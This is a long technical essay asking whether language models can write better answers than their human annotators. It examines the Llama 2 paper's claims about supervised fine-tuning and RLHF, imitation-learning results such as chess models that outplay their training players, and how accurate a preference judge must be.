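# Can models write better answers than their human annotators, and what does that mean for human-written training data?

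## What did the Llama 2 authors claim about annotation?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, after which it tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, useful or not. To turn the model into an assistant, developers have relied on people called annotators. Some write example answers for the model to imitate, and others mark which of the model's own answers are better.

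In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta described how they built a family of openly released models and a chatbot version, Llama 2-Chat. They argued that example answers limit a model to the level of the people who wrote them, while judgements between answers can help it exceed that level.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The Llama 2 paper includes a prompt that asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each element. One of Meta's annotators wrote both the prompt and a rhyming poem in reply. A human-written answer like this, meant for a model to imitate, is called a demonstration.

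In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers adjust the model so that it assigns a higher probability to each word of the demonstration, given the prompt and the words before it. The procedure doesn't distinguish better lines of the poem from worse ones. Touvron and colleagues chose this poem to illustrate high-quality data, but the line that should be about oxygen merely continues the sentence about nitrogen, and SFT trains the model towards that line as strongly as towards the other nine.

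Preference annotation starts from answers that the model wrote. Given the same prompt, the model produces two poems, and an annotator marks the better one, perhaps because the other skips boron or fails to rhyme. The annotator writes no poem. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model on them, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The basic quantity that Touvron and colleagues minimised in training theirs was

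$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the answer the annotator rejected, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both poems get the same score, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen poem scores two points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13.

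The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the reward model learns which of two answers people tend to prefer but gets no direct information about how good either one is. Nathan Lambert makes the same point about the data in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes a poem, the reward model scores it, and training makes similar poems more or less likely depending on the score. Training also penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as. Some later methods skip the reward model and train on the annotators' choices directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) extends nearly all of its analysis of the annotator's role to these methods, because they too depend on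 human preferences.

### How Meta collected its data

Meta's team began supervised fine-tuning with public datasets but found that much of the third-party data lacked diversity and quality. They set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller set from annotators hired through vendors, and the model improved. They stopped collecting after 27,540 demonstrations.

The annotators were screened with four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension, writing style, the handling of sensitive topics and agreement with the team's own rankings of answers. In the last test, candidates wrote answers to at least six of eighteen prompts, and the team graded whether each answer was ready to use. Content managers then reviewed the annotators' work. They could fix an answer's grammar or improve its structure and style before approving it, and they sent back anything that needed major changes.

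The team collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, or about fifty for every demonstration. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, as the team added annotators and the annotators got faster. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and then had to choose one of two answers. To make the answers differ, the team drew them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the answer they chose: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better" or unsure. The team used these ratings in training, where a stronger preference called for a wider gap between the two answers' scores.

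Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and the team trained a reward model for each. The team excluded pairs in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. They asked annotators for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. Each new round of training used new comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model is less accurate on kinds of answers it wasn't trained on.

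### "Beyond Human Supervision"

The argument about human limits takes up three paragraphs under this heading in the paper's discussion. Touvron and colleagues admit there that many of them had started the project with a preference for demonstrations, which offer a denser signal: every word of a demonstration is something to learn from, while a comparison yields one choice. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. It won them over by working well for the money and time it took, and they credit a "synergy" between people and models during annotation. Their explanation of that synergy runs together five claims that call for different kinds of evidence:

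1. SFT learns the poor tail of human writing. Even proficient annotators vary, and a model that imitates all of them learns their worst answers too.
2. SFT has a ceiling. The model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators".
3. When the model produces answers for comparison, it may follow "writing trajectories that even the best annotators may not chart". A trajectory is the whole sequence of words that a model produces in response to a prompt.
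4. People can give useful judgements on answers beyond their own ability to write. The paper's analogy is that people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art, a comparison that needs testing like any other claim.
5. RLHF is what fundamentally drives the superior writing of language models, which shows in their surpassing human annotators at certain tasks.

Touvron and colleagues make these claims with varying confidence. They state the ceiling without qualification, as though it followed from the definition of imitation, but describe the new trajectories only as a "potential". The fifth claim is the strangest because they "posit" it, as one would a hypothesis, yet in the same sentence describe it as documented in two published studies.

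A reader can also accept some of the claims and reject others. If a model that has read thousands of mnemonic verses writes a better periodic-table poem than any annotator would, and annotators recognise it as better, then claims 3 and 4 are true of that poem. But the verse might come from pretraining, and RLHF might only have made the model produce it reliably, which would greatly weaken claim 5.

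Readers quickly took up the bold version. When the paper came out, Lambert reviewed it in *Llama 2*, a post in his AI research newsletter Interconnects. He called it the first paper to say outright that RLHF raises a model's ceiling, and said other research groups had played the method down as a tool for style or safety. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the fourth claim, that annotators can judge answers that are superior to the ones they write, as an ordinary advantage of preference annotation. When Thomas Scialom, one of the Llama 2 paper's lead authors, appeared on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*, the host told listeners that RLHF moves a model from the average human response towards "often superhuman quality". That was the host's summary, and it goes well beyond anything the paper measured.

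### The evidence in the paper

Touvron and colleagues support the claim about the poor tail with a chart of how answers from successive versions of Llama 2-Chat scored, starting with the SFT models. Over those versions, low-scoring answers become rarer and the whole distribution moves up. However, the scores come from the reward model, and the training aimed to raise them. The team also checked their reward models against ratings that three annotators gave on a seven-point scale and found the two broadly in line, so the shift probably reflects a real improvement. The chart compares versions of the model only with each other, so it doesn't show how any of them compared with the annotators.

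Touvron and colleagues also suggest that people "arguably" differ less when they compare answers than when they write them. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that when three annotators independently compared two chatbots' answers for helpfulness, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect, and was lowest where the chatbots were closest in quality. They consider such values usual for a subjective task. They report no matching measure of how much annotators' writing varies, so the comparison rests on their impression.

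The Llama 2 paper comes closest to a direct comparison of model and human in a check of 180 examples. To test the quality of their demonstrations, the team read the human-written answers alongside answers from the SFT model. They were surprised to find the model's answers "often competitive" with the handwritten ones, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them. That decision seems sensible, but the check is weak evidence about human limits. The paper does not report how often the model's answers matched or beat the human ones, or whether the readers knew which were which.

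The check also used a model that had not yet undergone RLHF. A model that imitates annotators well should produce answers like theirs, so parity is what we would expect from claims 1 and 2. This result doesn't support the claim that RLHF lets models surpass people, and if anything it shows how far a model could get without RLHF.

Each of the 1.4 million comparisons was between two model-written answers, so they don't show whether models write better than people. An annotator who marked the second periodic-table poem as significantly better than the first did not record whether either was better than the one a colleague had written by hand. The final human evaluation also included no human-written answers. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the largest Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

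Over the fourteen batches of comparisons, the share of pairs that annotators marked as negligibly different rose sharply, while the share with a clear winner fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that as the model improved, annotators faced two answers of equally high quality. They may well be right, but the same trend would appear if the variants had come to write alike, or if the remaining differences had become too fine for annotators to see. The ratings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so it is hard to say whether the trend supports or weakens the claim that people can judge beyond their own ability.

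### The two studies that the paper cites

The claim that models already surpass annotators because of RLHF depends on two papers from early 2023. Neither tests writing the kind of answers a chatbot gives.

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with human annotators at labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The labels included whether a tweet concerned content moderation and whether it favoured repealing an American internet law. ChatGPT, crowd-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and political science students they had trained all worked from the same instructions. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd-workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

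Accuracy here means agreement with the trained students' labels, on texts where two students had agreed. This measure could not have shown ChatGPT to be more accurate than the students. On the simplest task, sorting texts into relevant and irrelevant, ChatGPT matched their labels between 59% and 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. ChatGPT was more consistent than the students. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a lower one, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd-workers. But consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a program that made the same mistake on every run would also be perfectly consistent.

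Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, studied a task closer to writing. They gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate speech and asked it to say whether each was hateful and explain why in one sentence. ChatGPT agreed with the dataset on 80% of them. For 100 tweets, they had crowd-workers rate the explanations on seven-point scales and compared the ratings with those for the dataset's human-written statements. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher for clarity (5.39 against 4.68), but the difference in informativeness was not statistically significant.

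The human texts are terse notes on what a tweet implies, hardly written to compete on clarity. One tweet asked whether a certain far-right label had more of a future than another. The four-word human note attributes to the tweet's author the belief that non-white people are enemies. ChatGPT described the political group in full sentences, but in three attempts it called the tweet hateful once, not hateful once and unclear once. Readers' preference for grammatical sentences over dataset notes shows rather little about who writes better.

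In a second experiment in the same paper, crowd-workers rated the 159 tweets on which ChatGPT disagreed with the dataset, using a scale from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). When they saw only the tweet, their average rating was −0.41, closer to ChatGPT's label than to the dataset's. The average moved to −0.52 when they also saw ChatGPT's explanation, and to +0.29 when they saw the human note instead. Huang and colleagues call the human notes less convincing because 0.29 is nearer to zero, but those notes shifted the average much more, by 0.70 points against 0.11. Both kinds of explanation changed the ratings with a sentence or less of text, and Huang and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation could mislead people where ChatGPT is wrong.

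*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes later studies with similar results on the same kind of task. In one, GPT-3.5 beat crowd-workers on one of three classification tasks and matched them on the other two. In another, GPT-4 labelled political tweets better than human annotators. These studies are decent evidence that models of 2023 could replace crowd-workers for sorting short texts, but the same doesn't necessarily hold for writing answers.

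The two cited studies also cannot support the claim about causes. Both tested ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF. Crediting RLHF with ChatGPT's advantage would require running the same tasks on the same underlying model without that training, and neither Gilardi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues did so. They studied whether ChatGPT could do an annotator's job and made no claim about which stage of training had made it able to.

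### Four meanings of "better than human"

"Surpassing human annotators" can mean at least four things, some much easier to achieve than others.

- Better than the average annotator: readers usually prefer the model's answer to a typical answer from the people who supplied the demonstrations, working at their normal pace.
- Better than the best annotator: the model's answer beats what the strongest writer in that pool would have supplied under the same conditions.
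- Better than an expert with ample time: the model's answer beats that of someone who knows the subject well and is free to look things up, draft and revise.
- Better than anyone: no person could have written an answer as good, whatever their skill and however long they had.

The best annotator falls short of an expert with ample time partly because of working conditions. The person who wrote the periodic-table poem may have been able to give oxygen its own line, and might have done so with another fifteen minutes. A demonstration records what someone wrote on a particular day for a certain fee, so a model that improves on it has not necessarily exceeded that person's ability.

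The Llama 2 passage moves between these meanings. Its claims about a ceiling and the trajectories beyond it concern the best annotators. The evidence for models "surpassing human annotators" concerns average annotators at most, namely crowd-workers in the study of labels and the writers of dataset notes in the study of hate speech. The 180-example check found parity with an unspecified mix of Meta's annotators. The paper has no evidence and makes no explicit claim about experts with ample time or the limits of what anyone could write.

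The higher the standard, the harder it is to measure whether a model has met it. Participants in an information retrieval seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, described this problem for labelling in the *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023). If human labels are the only gold standard, a system that outperforms the people who made them will go undetected, because each correction it makes counts as an error. With written answers, a judge can avoid this problem by comparing the model's answer with the human one without assuming that either is correct. But the judge is usually a person too, so a verdict that the model wrote something beyond human ability, the fourth claim in Meta's list, is only as reliable as that person's ability to recognise such writing.

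## Why might a model be limited by the people who wrote its training answers?

Meta's team offered no experiment to show that supervised fine-tuning caps a model at the level of its annotators. The claim can seem self-evident, because the training aims only to make the model match what people wrote, not improve on it. But a model that meets this aim exactly can still outperform everyone whose answers it learned from, depending on how it picks its words after training and which mistakes the annotators have in common.

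### The target of supervised fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $q$ is the distribution that prompts come from, and $y$ is an answer in the training data. $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the annotators as a group would write that answer, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would. $\theta$ is the model's internal numbers, the only things training can change. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its words' probabilities.

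The loss is lowest when $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. Suppose 70% of annotators answer a question correctly and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A model that gives the right answer 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 90% of the time has a loss of 0.76. Training would push the more accurate model back towards making the mistake 30% of the time, because the loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is right.

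Research on imitation in robots and games starts from the same aim. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives the main objective as replicating the behaviour of "the expert", a term it uses for one or more proficient agents. When the expert is a group, the limit on the model depends on whether the group's members make the same mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the cap for a group. In their setting, $k$ experts face the same kinds of question, a random one of them answers each, and a model learns from unlimited data of this sort. Its answers then follow the average of the experts' distributions:

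$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores, and at least one expert must do as well or better. This is a lower cap than the one Meta's team described. A perfect imitator performs like the average annotator, and it matches the best one only if they are all equally good.

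### Three players and nine positions

Three chess players face the same nine positions, each with one good move. Each player blunders in three positions, always ones where the other two find the good move, so each scores 6 out of 9.

A model that imitates the trio perfectly gives the good move a probability of two thirds in every position and the blunder one third. If it picks moves at those rates, it averages 6 out of 9, as the proof shows it must, but if it always plays the most probable move, it scores 9. The training is the same in both cases and doesn't label which moves are good.

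The temperature setting covers the range between these two ways of choosing. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature in effect holds a vote among the players, because it shifts probability toward their most common move. The model plays the good move two thirds of the time at temperature 1, four fifths of the time at 0.5, and about 99.9% of the time at 0.1.

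The vote works here because the blunders fall in different places. Suppose the second player corrects one of her own blunders but starts making one of the first player's. She still scores 6, but in that position two players out of three now make the same bad move. A model that plays the most common move will make it every time, although the third player would have got it right. With enough shared blunders, the vote does worse than any of the voters:

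| Positions where two players make the same blunder | Each player's score | Model that samples at the players' rates | Model that plays the most common move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Even the perfect score in the first row requires only moves that at least one player found. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates two standards. A model may beat the best single person over a whole set of questions, or it may beat, on each question, whoever answers that question best. The model with 9 points easily meets the first standard but only ties on the second, since in every position at least one player finds the good move. Cunningham argues that a model can't get past the second standard by smoothing out noise alone and would need something more, such as combining what different people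 know.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms its best expert exactly when it would also do so by always choosing its most likely answer. They also showed that this can happen when the model learns from only one expert. If that expert usually gives the best answer and otherwise picks at random, the best answer is more common than any mistake, so the model can choose it more consistently than the expert does.

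They tested the idea on about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free online chess server. They built training sets from these games that left out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then trained a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models weren't shown the board or given the rules or any player's rating. Each model got its own rating by playing 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish, and it forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

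At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500, which put the first about 500 points above its best training players. As the theory predicts, both models exceeded those limits only at low temperatures. This is the clearest evidence that a model can outperform the people it learned from without any feedback.

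The gain was also uneven across positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally make game-losing mistakes, each at a different moment.

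The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player mostly by missing things that the other weaker players also miss. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating cut-offs.

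This explanation is plausible but not established. The three datasets differ in both skill and variety, and the measure covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Variety is also not quite what the theory requires, because players who choose between several equally good moves add variety without adding errors for the vote to remove.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

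### Writers who know different things

The proof of the cap assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of cooking questions, and a cook does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If both write half of the answers on each subject, a model that imitates them perfectly also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, the model scores 84%, even at temperature 1.

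Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, derived the condition that two experts $a$ and $b$ must meet for an imitator to beat them both in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

$r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the training answer to it. Experts who are more likely to have written the training answer to a question must also tend to answer it better.

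Abreu and colleagues tested this and two other ways a model might exceed the cap. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that a model could not have learned them in pretraining. They then trained a language model on paragraphs about these facts, written by simulated experts with partly wrong beliefs.

In the first experiment, each expert was right about a random share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right only 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. For each question, about twenty experts gave the correct answer and the other eighty gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was the most common even without a majority.

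The second experiment divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a speciality. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other topics.

The third experiment was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first half of a chain of facts and another knew the second half. One example is the birthplace of a company's founder. The model knew nearly all the individual facts but completed only 34% of the chains, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the phrasing in the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it completed more than 60%. This is the only one of the three experiments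 in which a model gave answers that none of its sources could have given, and the experts in it never wrote anything false. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is artificial and that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

A model's dependence on who writes about each subject is a problem for supervised fine-tuning. Text on the internet comes largely from people who chose their subject, though Cunningham points out that this can backfire, since a chatbot asked about the character of Virgos will answer like an astrologer. Paid annotators have less choice. Cunningham warns that fine-tuning on their answers shifts a model towards imitating non-experts, and could make it worse at using the specialist knowledge it learned earlier. Meta's annotators could write their own prompts, which may have helped them stay with subjects they knew.

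Another approach is to work out who is good at what and weight the demonstrations accordingly, so that a skilled minority can outweigh the majority, which is impossible in a plain vote. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, did this without skill labels by estimating each person's expertise in each situation while training the model. On robot control, simple grid games and chess, their method beat competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, and the resulting model could beat even the best demonstrator.

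### Self-play with a human target

Chen and colleagues tried to get more out of a fixed set of demonstrations by having a model compete with earlier versions of itself. They took inspiration from AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who wins, but no such rules exist for a chatbot's answers, so their method, SPIN, always counts the demonstration as the winner.

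In each round, the current model answers the prompts in the demonstration set. Developers then train a new version to favour the demonstrations over those answers, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the demonstration, $y'$ is the current model's answer, $\theta_t$ marks the current model and $\theta$ the new one. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new version closer to the current one. The formula has the same form as the loss for a reward model, except that no annotator compares the two answers. The new version then supplies the answers for the next round.

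Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. More passes of ordinary SFT over the full dataset added less than a point.

The demonstrations still limit what this process can achieve. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, which is also the optimum for SFT. The scores could rise because the model had not yet reached that optimum. For example, when asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the starting model made up exact percentages, whereas the assistant in the demonstration said it had no current data. After one round, the model's answer no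 longer contained percentages.

SPIN would make a model worse if it were already better than its data. If the model played the good move 99% of the time in one of the nine chess positions, SPIN would push that rate back towards two thirds, the rate at which the players chose it. Chen and colleagues say that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling". But their experiment can't show where a human ceiling lies, because the demonstrations came from OpenAI's models.

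### Which errors survive

Averaging removes slips, the mistakes that an annotator makes once and that few others make in the same place. The line in Meta's periodic-table poem that mentions oxygen only to finish the sentence about nitrogen is probably one of these. It's unlikely that several annotators wrote the same poem, so the model probably can't average out the slip from other versions of it. But a model also learns from similar requests, and if most annotators give every item its own line when a prompt asks for that, the most likely continuation is a line about oxygen. The chess models must have generalized in a similar way, since most games soon reach a position that nobody in the data has played before.

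Averaging keeps the errors that annotators share. If most of them believe the same myth about nutrition, or skip checking their facts because the fee doesn't cover the time, a lower temperature makes the model repeat the error more reliably than they do. Averaging also can't supply a skill that all the annotators lack. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) describes robot tasks, such as moving a plate of loose tomatoes, at which skilled operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts, so there were almost no successful demonstrations to imitate.

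"Capped by the most skilled annotators" can therefore put the limit too high or too low. A model that samples faithfully from what it learned performs like the average annotator, well below the best. At a low temperature, it can do better than all of them if their errors are scattered, or worse than all of them if their errors coincide. The claim is more accurate for tasks like the poem than for chess moves or facts, because a vote selects the most common answer, and the most common way to finish a line of verse is seldom the best.

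A low temperature also suppresses rare answers regardless of why they are rare. If one annotator in ten would write a much better poem than the others, lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to write a poem like it. For the model to learn to favour that poem, someone has to compare it with the others and prefer it, and demonstrations alone don't include those comparisons.

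## How can choosing between answers take a model past the people choosing?

Suppose a model writes sixteen poems about the first ten elements. Most may be worse than what an annotator would have written, but the best could be better. By picking out the best poem, the annotator gives the model something to imitate without writing anything herself. Whether the model learns to write better poems than she does depends on how much its poems vary and how reliably she can tell which is best.

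### From choices to training

Annotators can't read every answer that a model produces during training, so the reward model scores the answers in their place. Its loss treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of which answer an annotator will choose. If one poem scores two points above another, the predicted chance that an annotator will choose it is 88%. Training widens the gap slightly if she chooses that poem, but pushes the scores the other way more than seven times as hard if she chooses the other one.

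Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the same kind of loss to train simulated robots. They compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Ratings also rank players who have never played each other. Similarly, a reward model can rank two poems that no annotator has compared, even poems written after the annotators made their choices.

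Meta's team used these scores in a procedure called rejection sampling. For each prompt, the latest version of Llama 2-Chat wrote several answers, the reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on the highest-scoring one. This last step is still imitation, so the limits of SFT apply, but the model now imitates its own best answers. Only the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the candidates, and the smaller versions learned from its selected answers.

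The team plotted the highest and median scores among N answers, for N from 1 to 100. As N grew, the median stayed flat while the highest score kept rising. The team interpreted the growing gap between the two as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer.

The gain from choosing between answers depends on their variety, because the best answers are among the rare ones. A higher temperature makes rare answers more likely. For a version of Llama 2-Chat that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 candidate answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. By contrast, the chess models that outplayed the players whose games they were trained on needed a temperature near zero, which suppresses rare moves.

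The team repeated this cycle several times. In later rounds they added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that updates the model after each batch of scored answers, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model.

A model can also lose abilities from one cycle to the next. The third RLHF version, which the team trained only on selected answers from the second, was worse than earlier versions at rhyming lines of poetry. The team then added the top-scoring answers from all previous rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, though they gave no figures.

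### Sixteen answers and an imperfect judge

To see how accurate the judge has to be, suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An annotator always writes answers of quality 1.5, which is better than about 93% of the model's.

The best of 16 answers from the model has an average quality of 1.77. If the annotator always recognises the best one, and the model learns to write like the answers she picks, the model will surpass her. She doesn't have to write an answer that good or describe one.

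Now suppose that the judge sees each answer's quality plus a random error with standard deviation $s$, and picks the answer that looks best. The average quality of the pick is

$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}$$

With an error as large as the variation in quality ($s = 1$), this comes to 1.25, which is below the annotator's level.

| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Random pairs judged correctly | Average quality of the pick from 16 |
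|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.58 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.79 |

In this example, the judge has to get about 82% of random pairs right for the model to match the annotator's own writing. A judge who gets 75% right still improves the model a lot, from 0 to 1.25, but it stays below the annotator.

The judge's scores also exaggerate the improvement. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the judge overrated it. With $s = 1$ the two matter equally, so the judge would score its picks at 2.50 on average, twice their real quality. Meta's chart may exaggerate improvement in the same way, because its rising line shows the reward model's scores.

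Drawing more answers or combining judges can make up for a mediocre judge. With $s = 1$, the pick from 40 answers averages 1.53. If four annotators each have an error of 1 and their errors are independent, their average judgement has an error of 0.5, and the average for the pick from 16 answers rises to 1.58. A reward model trained on the choices of many annotators can benefit in a similar way, so it may judge better than any one of them.

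But as with demonstrations, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the annotators share. If they all overrate confident answers, the reward model will learn to overrate them too, and drawing more answers will turn up more confident ones.

Repeating the process yields less each time. Suppose the judge is perfect and the model learns to write exactly like the selected answers. Choosing the best of 16 from the new model is then the same as choosing the best of 256 from the old one, which averages about 2.8. The first round added nearly 1.8 and the second adds only about 1.1, because the selected answers vary less than the original ones.

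How good was the judge that trained Llama 2-Chat? Meta's team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and checked how often their reward models gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had chosen. The helpfulness reward model, on the helpfulness comparisons, agreed with the annotators at these rates:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
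| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 scored 58.6% on the same comparisons when the team asked it to choose the better answer. In the example above, a judge who got 63.2% of random pairs right would pick answers with an average quality of about 0.7, far below the annotator's. This estimate probably underestimates the reward model, because the test counts every disagreement with the annotator as the model's mistake, even where the annotator was wrong or unsure, and the pairs weren't random draws from a single model.

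The low agreement on near-ties matters because surpassing a good writer requires fine judgements. Meta's team say that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the model, and that is true of getting rid of bad answers. But in the example, a judge who always picked the second-best of 16 answers would average 1.28, which would leave the model behind the annotator.

### Backflips and ranked failures

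The idea of learning from people's judgements about things they can't do themselves is older than chatbots. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. They watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

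People taught the robot a backflip that they could not have demonstrated, since that would have meant controlling its joints from moment to moment. But the example is a favourable one, because anyone can see whether the robot has landed upright.

The results were worse where the clips were harder to judge. In the video game Q\*bert, the method learned well when a program compared the clips by their true scores, but it never got past the first level with human judgements. Christiano and colleagues suggest short clips of the game may be confusing. The learning method was the same in both cases, so the quality of the judgements probably made the difference.

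They also tested whether people could make all their comparisons at the start. This worked badly, because the system soon behaved in ways that the early clips didn't show. In the table tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. This supports Meta's decision to collect new comparisons in every round.

A learned reward can sometimes be useful well beyond the behaviour that people have judged. One example is T-REX, a method that fits a reward function to a ranking of poor demonstrations and then trains a robot to maximise that reward. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that on two of three simulated movement tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the robots did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality tested.

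A robot that perfectly copied the best of those demonstrations would only match it. But if demonstrations in which the robot moves further always rank higher, the reward function learned from that ranking can give the robot an even higher score for moving further than it did in any of them.

This only works if someone can tell which of two demonstrations is better, as *SLOT-V* (2022), which adapts T-REX to robot arms, points out. The demonstrations also have to differ in quality, and whatever makes the mediocre ones better than the poor ones has to keep improving results at higher levels. Distance travelled meets this last condition, but many features of writing don't. If the better of two weak essays is usually the longer one, a reward model could learn to favour length, and a model that kept writing longer essays to match would eventually write worse ones.

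### Does a reward model add any information?

It is puzzling that developers use a reward model when they could train the language model directly on the annotators' choices and skip a step that can only lose information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from, and may contain less. People contribute nothing new when the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

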